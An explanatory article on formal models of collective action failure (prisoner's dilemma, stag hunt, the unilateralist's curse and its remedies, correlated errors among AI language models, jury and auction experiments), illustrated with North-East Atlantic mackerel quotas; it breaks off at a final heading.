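# Formal models of collective action failure: the unilateralist's curse, Moloch and Goodhart's law

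## Collective action failures and the vocabulary for describing them

A collective action failure is an outcome that is worse for the members of a group than another they could have reached by acting differently together. Researchers in economics, biology, politics and philosophy study such failures, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The unilateralist's curse, Moloch and Goodhart's law are three models that come up often in writing about rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence. Each describes a different way a group can reach an outcome that none of its members wanted.

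The mackerel fishery of the North-East Atlantic is a well-documented case. The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland all claim a share of the same stock. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises these governments, recommends a maximum catch. Since 2010 the governments have had no total quota that all of them accept, so they declare their own. Part of the difficulty is that Iceland is a newcomer, whose landings rose from 4,222 tonnes in 2006 to 159,263 in 2011. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), the separate quotas have led to catches 39% above the advice on average. For 2024 ICES advised at most 739,386 tonnes, the declared quotas added up to 990,582, and the fleets caught 897,701. By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to about 2.74 million tonnes, below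 ICES's danger limit of 3.07 million, the lowest level that has produced good numbers of young fish in the past.

ICES then cut its advice for 2026 to 174,357 tonnes, 70% less than the year before, partly because of overfishing, but also because the stock had been producing few young fish and ICES had revised its model. Four of the coastal states noted the advice and settled on 299,010 tonnes, according to a text that the Scottish Government published. In ICES's projections, that catch leaves a 57% chance that the spawning stock will still be below the limit in 2027, against 50% for the advised catch and 39% for no fishing.

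The stock has since done somewhat better than that. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, reports that the advice for 2027 is just under 352,000 tonnes and that the states have still struggled to agree on shares. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l’Atlantique* (2026) notes that even the doubled figure means an 11% cut in catches. If that cut is measured against this year's catch, the fleets are taking roughly 395,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES advised for this year.

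Presumably none of these governments wants a depleted sea. But a government that cuts its catch alone bears the whole loss and shares the recovery with the others.

An outcome is Pareto-inferior (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if some other available outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium as a set of choices that "counters" itself, where one set counters another if each player's choice in the first is a best reply to the other players' choices in the second. An equilibrium is stable but need not be good for anybody, and the troublesome equilibria are the ones that are also Pareto-inferior.

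Many researchers call roughly that combination a "social dilemma". *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* defines this as a game with at least one Nash equilibrium that is worse for all the players than some other outcome. "Collective action failure" is a broader term because it also covers bad outcomes that well-meaning people reach by mistake, which need not be equilibria.

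### The payoff table

Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the table, cooperating means giving up 1 so that the other player gains 2, and defecting means doing nothing. Game theorists call this the donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) gives the general form, in which helping has a cost *c* to the helper and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*. Two helpers then get *b* − *c* each, a lone helper gets −*c*, a player who receives help without returning it gets *b*, and two defectors get nothing. The table uses *b* = 2 and *c* = 1.

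If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Either way, Row gets 1 more by defecting, which is the amount Row would give up by doing the favour. Row does not have to guess what Column will do, or even know Column's payoffs. Column can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 0, when both could have had 1 by cooperating.

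Mutual defection is the table's only Nash equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is Pareto-inferior. The outcome with payoffs of −1 and 2 is unfair to the lone cooperator, but it is not wasteful in the Pareto sense, because any change that helps the cooperator takes something away from the exploiter.

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which defecting is best for each player whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The donation game is a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on the general game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, with discovering it, and the mathematician Albert Tucker with the story behind the name. In the story, a prosecutor offers each of two suspects, held in separate cells, freedom in return for testimony against the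 other. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not defect in every round. Nash commented on a draft of their report that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round, which is the case the table describes, because a long series of linked rounds is a different game.

Every trade between strangers contains a small prisoner's dilemma, though contracts, courts and reputations usually keep people from noticing it. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Bill, who owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. If a cap is worth 1 to its present owner and 2 to the other person, and gains and losses are measured from their starting positions, the payoffs are exactly those in the table above.

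The temptation to defect remains in larger populations. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that when *N* players meet one another at random, defectors are ahead of cooperators by an average of *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1). With 101 players and the table's values, the gap is 1.02. The extra 0.02 arises because cooperators cannot receive their own help. The gap does not depend on how many players cooperate.

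### The stag hunt and the commons

In a stag hunt, cooperating is a player's best choice if the other player cooperates too, but leaves the player worse off otherwise. In Rousseau's example, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, because neither hunter gains by leaving a partner who stays. Hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium, and it is the safe one, because hunting the stag has a higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than 75% likely to join. Talking can remove this doubt about the partner. As Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does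 best by hunting the stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who promises to cooperate does better by breaking the promise, even if the other player believes it.

A tragedy of the commons involves many agents and a resource open to all of them. Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in a 1968 article in *Science*, using the example of herders on a shared pasture. If there are ten herders, an extra cow might earn its owner 3 but do 10 worth of damage to the grass, which all ten bear equally. The owner gains 3 and loses 1, so he adds the cow. When all ten do this, each gains 3 and loses 10. The mackerel states are in much the same position, though there are few of them and they can negotiate. Unlike in the payoff table, complete restraint is not the ideal in a commons, since a pasture that nobody grazes (or a stock that nobody fishes) feeds no one. The incentive to take more also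 grows as others hold back.

### Three sources of failure

In the prisoner's dilemma and the commons, collective action fails because interests conflict. Each agent knows what it wants and how to get it, so more information would not help, but its actions harm the others more than they benefit the agent itself. This kind of failure requires the conflict to be partial. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, no outcome is better for both than another, so the two cannot fail collectively. Dafoe and colleagues argue that such pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each if games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

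Moloch belongs among the failures caused by conflicting interests. The word is the writer Scott Alexander's name for competitive processes that make agents sacrifice values they share. Moloch was a god in the Hebrew Bible reputed to demand child sacrifice. Allen Ginsberg addressed the second part of his poem *Howl* to him, and Alexander took the name from Ginsberg for his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", as Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* recounts. Ruby and Ravid, in *Moloch*, a short reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their rivals do. They all lose time, and none gets more money. The entry defines the situation as "a bad Nash equilibrium", which is slightly too broad. In a stag hunt, two hunters who both chase hares are also in a bad equilibrium, but they are not competing; each lacks assurance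 that the other will hunt the stag. The stag hunt therefore fits only loosely under conflicting interests, and people who use the word Moloch do not always distinguish the two situations.

A group can also fail when its members all want the same thing, through honest error about a shared interest. This is the territory of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, coined the term by analogy with the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to have overestimated what the prize is worth. They consider cases in which any one member of a group can do something that affects everyone, and each member acts on its own estimate of whether it would do good. If the idea is a bad one, it takes only one person who overrates it enough. A sports team plans a surprise party for its coach,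 one player decides that it would be more fun to tell him, and that is the end of the surprise. In a weightier example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, with ruinous results for farmland. (Austin was partly after something to shoot, so the party is the purer case.)

Nobody in the model is selfish, and individual estimates are unbiased, meaning they are as likely to be too low as too high. The problem would disappear if every member knew the true value of the initiative, whereas Row and Column can know every payoff in their table and still defect.

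The remaining source is a faulty measure of the goal. People usually pursue a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The mackerel figures suggest how this can happen. The state of the stock depends on how many fish die, but in practice a quota limits the catch that the authorities know about. A skipper can meet the quota by fishing less or by reporting less, and only fishing less helps the mackerel. ICES gives its catch figures from before 2000 very little weight because it suspects considerable under-reporting in those years. Unlike the other two models, Goodhart's law can apply to a single person with a badly chosen target. The failure becomes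 collective when many people work to the same target.

Real cases rarely come from one source alone, and it can be hard to tell from the outside which one is at work. A government that declares a large mackerel quota may be trying to take what it can before the others do, or it may sincerely think that the scientists are too pessimistic. Such doubt can be sincere because more than 40% of the spawning stock that ICES forecast for 2027 consisted of two- and three-year-old fish whose numbers rested on assumptions about breeding. Bostrom and colleagues find the same ambiguity in United Nations Security Council vetoes, some of which presumably serve the national interest of the country casting them, while others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. The different causes need different remedies. Pooling the evidence may persuade governments that are sincerely optimistic, but a government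 that profits from overfishing will still have the same reason to overfish.

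## The unilateralist's curse: why one mistaken optimist is enough

Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet cheaply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a time when any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could do it alone. Nineteen of them study the idea and decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, changing the climate for everyone.

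### The model

Suppose N agents can each carry out an initiative whose true value to the common good is V*. Nobody knows V*, which may be positive or negative. Each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent, and each is at most x with probability F(x). Each agent acts if its own estimate is above zero, and the initiative happens if even one agent acts.

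Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V* is negative. An agent will favour it only if its error is larger than −V*, the distance from the true value up to zero. That has probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the agent holds back with probability F(−V*). The group avoids the harm only if all N agents hold back. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that everyone holds back is F(−V*)^N. The chance that somebody acts is what remains:

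P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In their main example, Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and set V* at −1. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within 1 of the truth. A single agent holds back with probability F(1) = 0.841, and so wrongly acts 15.9% of the time. With two agents the chance of a wrong action is 29.2%, with four it is 49.9%, with five 57.8% and with twenty 96.8%. (The paper has the probability passing 50% with four agents. The formula puts four just under, and the fifth takes the group past even odds.)

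Agents are less likely to misjudge a worse initiative. At V* = −2, a single agent errs only 2.3% of the time, though the chance that at least one of twenty agents acts is still 36.9%. For a group of five, the expected harm (the probability of acting times the size of the loss) is greatest when V* is close to −1, because slightly bad initiatives usually go ahead but do little damage, while terrible ones rarely go ahead.

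*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper that preceded the article, contains a short proof that P, the probability that at least one member acts, approaches 1 as the group grows. If members judge independently, the probability that they all hold back is the product of their individual probabilities of holding back, which shrinks towards zero as members are added. The only exception is an initiative so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

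The group rarely misses a good initiative. If V* = +1, five agents miss it only when all five underestimate its value by more than 1, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. So a group of unbiased agents is, as a group, strongly biased towards acting.

Making everyone a little pessimistic reduces the risk, but the risk still grows with the size of the group. Suppose each agent tends to undervalue initiatives by 1, so that the harmful one looks like −2 on average. At least one of five such agents wrongly acts 10.9% of the time, but with thirty agents the figure is 49.9%, the same as for four unbiased agents. In their draft, Bostrom and colleagues allow that the curse and a shared pessimism may happen to cancel out at some group sizes, but they suspect that this is rare.

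### Auctions and juries

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described the winner's curse in 1971, as Thaler (1988) recounts in *The Winner's Curse*. When several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract that would be worth the same to any of them, the one with the most optimistic experts tends to win and overpay. The engineers therefore said that a company should feel ill if it beats fifty rivals to a tract. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winner's curse would lead us to expect a large gap, though Thaler notes that the gap does not prove anyone bid irrationally.

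The effect is easy to produce with a jar of coins. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions among business students in Boston, selling jars of coins or paper clips. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. Here too, a general tendency to guess low did not stop the most optimistic bidders from bidding too much.

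The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as the winner's curse in auctions, except that a mistaken unilateralist harms everyone, not just themselves. Some of the defences bidders use therefore carry over. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), a background paper on the economics prize for Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, bidders who understand the problem bid less than their best estimate, and less still when the value is more uncertain. The winner's curse is also milder in auctions with rising open bids, because bidders learn from seeing when their rivals drop out. Similarly, a nation can learn from knowing that nineteen others have looked into sulphates and declined to use them.

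Bostrom and colleagues also call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about majority votes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: an odd number of voters choose between two options, all have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and they vote independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter errs 15.9% of the time, a majority of three errs 6.8% of the time and a majority of five 3.1%.

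A larger group therefore decides better if it acts on its median or average estimate. In a unilateralist situation, however, it acts on its highest estimate, which tends to become less accurate as the group grows. With five agents and standard normal errors, the average estimate is typically off by about 0.45, while the highest exceeds the truth by 1.16 on average. With a hundred agents, the average is typically off by only 0.1, but the highest exceeds the truth by 2.5 on average.

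Economists worked out much of this arithmetic thirty years before the curse was named. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compared two ways for two fallible reviewers to screen projects. In a "polyarchy" either reviewer can accept a project, and in a "hierarchy" both must. If each reviewer accepts a bad project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². At p = 15.9%, these probabilities are 29.2% and 2.5%. However, the hierarchy also rejects more good projects.

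They show that which system is better depends on the projects that divide the reviewers, since the two systems give the same result when the reviewers agree. Letting either reviewer go ahead is therefore a good rule only if the projects on which they disagree are worth doing on average. A similar question is useful for a would-be unilateralist: of all the ideas that only one of several competent people liked, how many turned out well?

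The curse works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's participation. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse mythology, in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the beloved god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have the same weakness. If five agents each have a veto over an initiative worth +1, the chance that at least one wrongly uses it is again 57.8%.

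The curse also applies to reversible acts, although it is worse for irreversible ones like releasing a virus. Others still have to spend resources undoing what the optimist did, and the harm may come before anyone notices. The optimist may also do it again, and both sides may end up spending heavily to counter each other.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, a well-meaning agent in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to act (or to block) alone, until the group as a whole could expect to do neither too much nor too little. The paper describes three ways to achieve this.

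One remedy is for the agents to share their data and reasoning. They may come to agree, and even if they only average their estimates, the errors partly cancel. But discussion takes time, disagreement often survives it, and an agent may not know who else is in a position to act. Sometimes discussion is also dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. They cannot safely consult every laboratory that might make the same discovery.

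An agent can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its choice changes the outcome only when nobody else has acted, in which case the others have presumably judged the initiative to be bad, and their judgement is evidence. So the agent should estimate what the initiative is worth on the assumption that all the others would decline it, and act only if the answer is still positive. This means requiring a higher initial estimate before acting, and a higher one still in a larger group. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and all know one another's conclusions. This would remove the problem, but people rarely start from the same beliefs.

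The remaining option is for the agent to keep its opinion but give up the decision, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for handing over the decision will remove the bias. If only the tallest member of the group may act, for example, the others' optimism no longer matters, and the tallest is as likely to err one way as the other. Bostrom and colleagues do not expect anyone to adopt this rule. They suggest deferring to laws and customs where these exist, holding a majority vote where they do not, and imagining how a vote would go where one is impossible.

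Scientists have agreed on collective restraint before without needing a new law. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. They held to this until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could help someone make a biological weapon.

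It is unclear who should vote. A vote limited to those able to act leaves out agents who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea, as well as the many people the result would affect. But outsiders cannot judge whether a secret is too dangerous to release without being told what it is.

The table compares decision rules for a group of five, with the same normally distributed errors as before. The harmful initiative is worth −1 and the good one +1.

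| Decision rule | Wrongly acts on the harmful initiative | Rightly acts on the good initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent can act | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One fixed agent decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all five estimates decides | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Averaging the agents' estimates works better than voting because a vote counts an agent who is barely in favour as much as one who is certain. But averaging requires everyone to report their estimate honestly, which is hard to expect in a real dispute. A majority vote gets most of the benefit and is less easily swayed by one eccentric estimate.

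The right-hand column shows how caution affects good initiatives. Moving from free action to a majority vote stops 55 of every 100 harmful initiatives and loses 3 of every 100 good ones. If a harmful initiative does as much harm as a good one does good, the vote is worse than free action only when good initiatives outnumber harmful ones by more than about 18 to 1. Letting one fixed agent decide stops fewer harmful initiatives (42) and loses more good ones (16), so free action is better once good initiatives are more than about 2.6 times as common as harmful ones. Someone who thinks the world owes its progress to people like Galileo, who did not wait for a majority, is in effect assuming that this ratio is high.

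The model also assumes that the first action settles the outcome. Often it does not, and a permissive first step does little harm if a series of strict ones follows. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it should trouble a researcher whose computer search has turned up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. This looks like a unilateralist situation because many other researchers could propose the same molecule, but the drug still faces years of trials meant to catch bad drugs, so stopping at this stage makes little sense.

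Armstrong also finds it hard to believe that one city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because governments have long experience of negotiating about such things. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has not yet built such protections. Leaded petrol is his example of poor regulation, because governments in the 1920s were in no position to catch the harm and the inventor's own judgement was the only check.

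### When agents share their errors

All these figures depend on independent errors. Nations read the same climate science, and scientists in one field have often had the same teachers. Suppose that each agent's error has a part that all the agents share and a part of its own. The correlation between two agents' errors is then 0 if nothing is shared and 1 if everything is. Shared errors change the chance that a group of five wrongly acts on the initiative worth −1:

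| Decision rule | Independent errors | Correlation 0.6 | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one agent can act | 57.8% | 38.0% | 15.9% |
| One fixed agent decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 11.8% | 15.9% |
| Average of all five estimates decides | 1.3% | 11.3% | 15.9% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because there are fewer independent chances for one agent to wrongly approve a harmful initiative, but they weaken the remedies much more. At a correlation of 0.6, a majority vote lets through nearly four times as many harmful initiatives as it does when errors are independent. When errors are fully shared, all five agents reach the same judgment, so the voting rule makes no difference. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) prove this for every rule of the form "act if at least k of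 n approve".

The middle column is close to what Li and Hai measured among AI systems. They had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as judging whether a program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim, and collected 174,384 votes. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority vote of three runs barely improved the decisions.

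For the purposes of the curse, a thousand identical copies of one AI model count as a single agent, because the extra copies add no risk that one of them will be unusually optimistic. But if the model misjudges an initiative, every copy misjudges it, and they will vote unanimously for the mistake. Nearly identical copies are still subject to the curse. Li and Hai show that if one approval is enough to act, the chance of acting approaches certainty as the group grows, at any correlation below 1, although correlation slows the increase.

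*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent agents a group is equivalent to when its members' errors are correlated. When their estimates are averaged, n agents with correlation γ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/γ, however large the group. For example, a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to about ten independent members, and five agents with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about one and a half.

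Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so if that pattern holds, panels of better models will be less independent.

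More recent results fit this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The 87% is better evidence of shared error than the vote's lower score, because a vote can also do worse than its best member when weaker members outnumber it.

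In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily calls to buy or sell 24 large American-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, three models from different companies, between February and November 2026. The models did not communicate, but when all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they all said to buy 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of equally accurate independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time. The correlation is so high largely because the models nearly always gave the same advice, so they were usually right and wrong on the same days.

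Li and Hai show that a unanimous "approve" can be weaker evidence than a divided vote that a proposal is good, if models tend to err together more on bad proposals than on good ones.

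## What rational agents would do, and what people do in experiments

One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for each agent to estimate the initiative's value assuming that their own decision is decisive, meaning that nobody else has acted. This estimate depends on how many other agents there are and how they decide.

### How high to set the bar

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be in a simple case. The true values of initiatives follow a standard normal distribution, so good and bad ones are equally common, and each agent's estimate contains random noise of the same size. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above about 1.

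In this set-up an estimate is, on average, half signal and half noise, so an agent that estimates 1 should expect a true value of 0.5. With four agents, an agent that follows the threshold therefore passes up some initiatives that it would expect to be clearly good if it were judging alone. It does this because it supposes that its decision is decisive, which means that the other three estimates are all below 1. If its own estimate is exactly 1, those lower estimates reduce the expected value from 0.5 to zero.

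The threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four agents wrongly acts on an initiative worth −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also raises the chance that the group misses an initiative worth +1 from less than 0.1% to 6.3%.

To find the threshold, an agent has to know how many others could act, how good initiatives of this kind usually are, how noisy the estimates are, and that the errors are independent. It also has to know that the others are using the same threshold. If one of two agents is naive and acts on any positive estimate, the other should act only if its own estimate is above 0.84, because a naive partner's inaction is stronger evidence against the initiative than a cautious partner's. If the partner never acts, its inaction provides no evidence and the threshold is zero.

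Bostrom and colleagues conclude that this method may typically be infeasible, because people are at best rough approximations of the agents in the model and can seldom put a number on the value of publishing a dangerous discovery. This is partly why they also propose voting and deferring to institutions.

### Why neither acting nor silence is stable

Agents face a further difficulty when they have only coarse information. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with the scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Each can write a paper about it or stay silent, and one paper is enough to make the discovery public. Publication is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each scientist receives a private signal, "good" or "harmful", which is right with probability *p*. They all want publication if it is good and silence if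 it is harmful.

Suppose that everyone simply follows their own signal. A scientist with a favourable signal is decisive only if all the others received unfavourable ones. One of those cancels the scientist's own signal, and the remaining *n* − 2 all count against publication. The probability that publication is good is then

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*n* − 2))

With three scientists and signals that are right 75% of the time, this probability is 25%. With fifteen scientists, it is about one in 1.6 million. So a scientist who believes the others are following their signals should stay silent whatever their own signal is, which means that following one's signal is not a Nash equilibrium.

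Universal silence is not an equilibrium either, at least when a single signal is accurate enough to justify acting on it. If the others stay silent regardless of what they think, their silence carries no information. A scientist with a favourable signal should then put the chance that publication is good at 75%, and write the paper. If the scientists would want publication only when they were at least 80% sure, a 75% signal would not be enough, and universal silence would be an equilibrium.

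Following one's signal can also be stable if missing a good paper is much worse than publishing a harmful one. Three scientists who would each publish given a 20% chance of doing good can all follow their signals, because the chance is 25% even when the other two hold back and one scientist's choice decides the outcome.

### The mixed equilibrium

Between these two cases, the only stable pattern in which everyone follows the same rule is for agents with an unfavourable signal to stay silent and agents with a favourable one to write with some probability *m*. An agent will randomise only if it expects writing and staying silent to be equally good.

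Take fifteen agents with 75% accurate signals, who want publication whenever it is more likely to be good than harmful. If publication is good, each of the others has a 75% chance of a favourable signal, so it writes with probability 0.75*m* and stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75*m*. If publication is harmful, it stays silent with probability 1 − 0.25*m*. The agent's own favourable signal puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of publication, and the silence of fourteen others has to bring them back to even:

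3 × ((1 − 0.75*m*) / (1 − 0.25*m*))^14 = 1

The fraction in brackets must therefore equal 3^(−1/14), or 0.9245, which gives *m* = 0.145. An agent that thinks publication would be good should write about 15% of the time.

More generally, if the agents want publication whenever the probability that it is good exceeds *q*,

*m* = (*r* − 1) / (*rp* − (1 − *p*)), where *r* = ((1 − *q*)*p* / (*q*(1 − *p*)))^(1/(*n* − 1))

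If the formula gives a number below 0, *m* is 0, and if it gives a number above 1, *m* is 1. The table shows how fifteen agents fare under this rule and under three others.

| Rule for fifteen agents | Harmful paper appears | Good paper is missed | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own signal | 98.7% | about 1 in a billion | 49% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One fixed agent decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
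| Majority vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Rationality more than halves the risk of a harmful paper, but fifteen rational agents acting separately still do worse than any one of them would alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* calls them "rather lousy". Strategic voting has the same known hazard. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* (2022) credits the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks with showing that a group whose members all reason as if their own vote were decisive can be less accurate than a single voter deciding for everyone.

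If all the agents must use the same probability *m*, no other value would give them fewer errors. Their problem is that they have no way to tell themselves apart. Letting one fixed agent decide is also an equilibrium here. The decider learns nothing from the others' silence, so it follows its own signal. If it stays silent, its unfavourable signal exactly cancels any other agent's favourable one. No agent therefore gains by deviating. But agents who cannot communicate may have no way to settle who decides.

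As the group grows, each agent writes less often, and the overall result barely changes. With 75% accurate signals, the chance of a harmful paper settles at 42% and the chance of missing a good one at 19%. Better signals reduce both errors considerably. The limits are 24% and 8% at 90% accuracy, and 56% and 30% at 60% accuracy. Demanding more certainty mostly trades fewer harmful papers for more missed good ones. If agents with 75% accurate signals want publication only when the paper is at least 70% likely to be good, the chance of a harmful paper in a very large group falls to 12%, but the chance of missing a good one rises to 69%.

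So the strict form of the curse, in which a large enough group is almost certain to do the harmful thing, depends on naive agents. In their abstract, Bostrom and colleagues say the result applies "if each agent acts on her own personal judgment". Rational agents still act somewhat too often. In the mixed equilibrium, the fifteen scientists publish about 62% of the time, although publication is good only half the time.

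The randomness in the mixed equilibrium comes mostly from the two-valued signal. When agents' confidence varies finely from one case to the next, they can get the same restraint without randomizing by acting only when they are unusually sure, as with the thresholds of Bostrom and colleagues. It is hard to imagine scientists choosing at random whether to publish, and an agent in a mixed equilibrium has no positive reason to use exactly the right probability, since it is indifferent between acting and not acting.

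### Juries and auctions

The argument about the scientists comes from work on juries that the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 1998. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, any juror can block it alone by voting to acquit, so the jury is in a unilateralist situation. A juror who privately leans towards innocence is decisive only if everybody else has voted to convict, which suggests that the defendant is guilty. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* summarises the result that unanimity leads strategic jurors to cast more votes for conviction than majority rule does. Under some conditions it also leads them to convict more innocent people, although the rule is meant to prevent this.

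Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with groups of three and six. Each participant drew a ball from one of two jars, which gave a private clue that was right 70% of the time. The group then voted on which jar it was. Under the unanimity rule, the theory predicts that a juror whose clue points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six. When participants voted without discussion, they did so a little over a third of the time in groups of three and nearly half the time in groups of six.

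People who followed only their clue would never have done this. The participants therefore took some account of being decisive, or behaved as if they did, and they voted to block less often in the larger group. But in groups of six they still did so more often than the theory predicts. That helps explain why the prediction about verdicts failed. The experimental juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, because one stray vote for acquittal among six jurors was enough to prevent a conviction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the votes and the verdicts with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, more often when the mistake lowers their payoff only slightly.

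In an auction, winning corresponds to being decisive. A bidder should estimate what the prize is worth given that everyone else valued it less, and bid accordingly. Bidders in laboratory experiments often don't. John Kagel and Dan Levin found in 1986 that experienced bidders made profits when three or four of them competed, but lost money when there were six or seven. A larger field calls for more caution, because outbidding six rivals is stronger evidence that a bidder has overestimated the prize than outbidding three, but the bidders became more aggressive. Economists who model this mistake call players "cursed" if they underestimate how much other people's choices reveal about what those people know.

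Oil companies seem to do better. Kenneth Hendricks and co-authors (2003) examined the American government's auctions of offshore oil and gas leases between 1954 and 1970. They compared the bids with what later drilling showed the tracts were worth, and found that the companies had largely allowed for the winner's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* takes this as a sign that some real agents reason as the theory requires. But the companies had advantages that a scientist with one dangerous discovery lacks. They bid repeatedly, employed specialists, and paid for their own mistakes. A firm that keeps overbidding loses money and may have to leave the business, while a harmful unilateral act mainly harms other people.

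### A direct test of the curse

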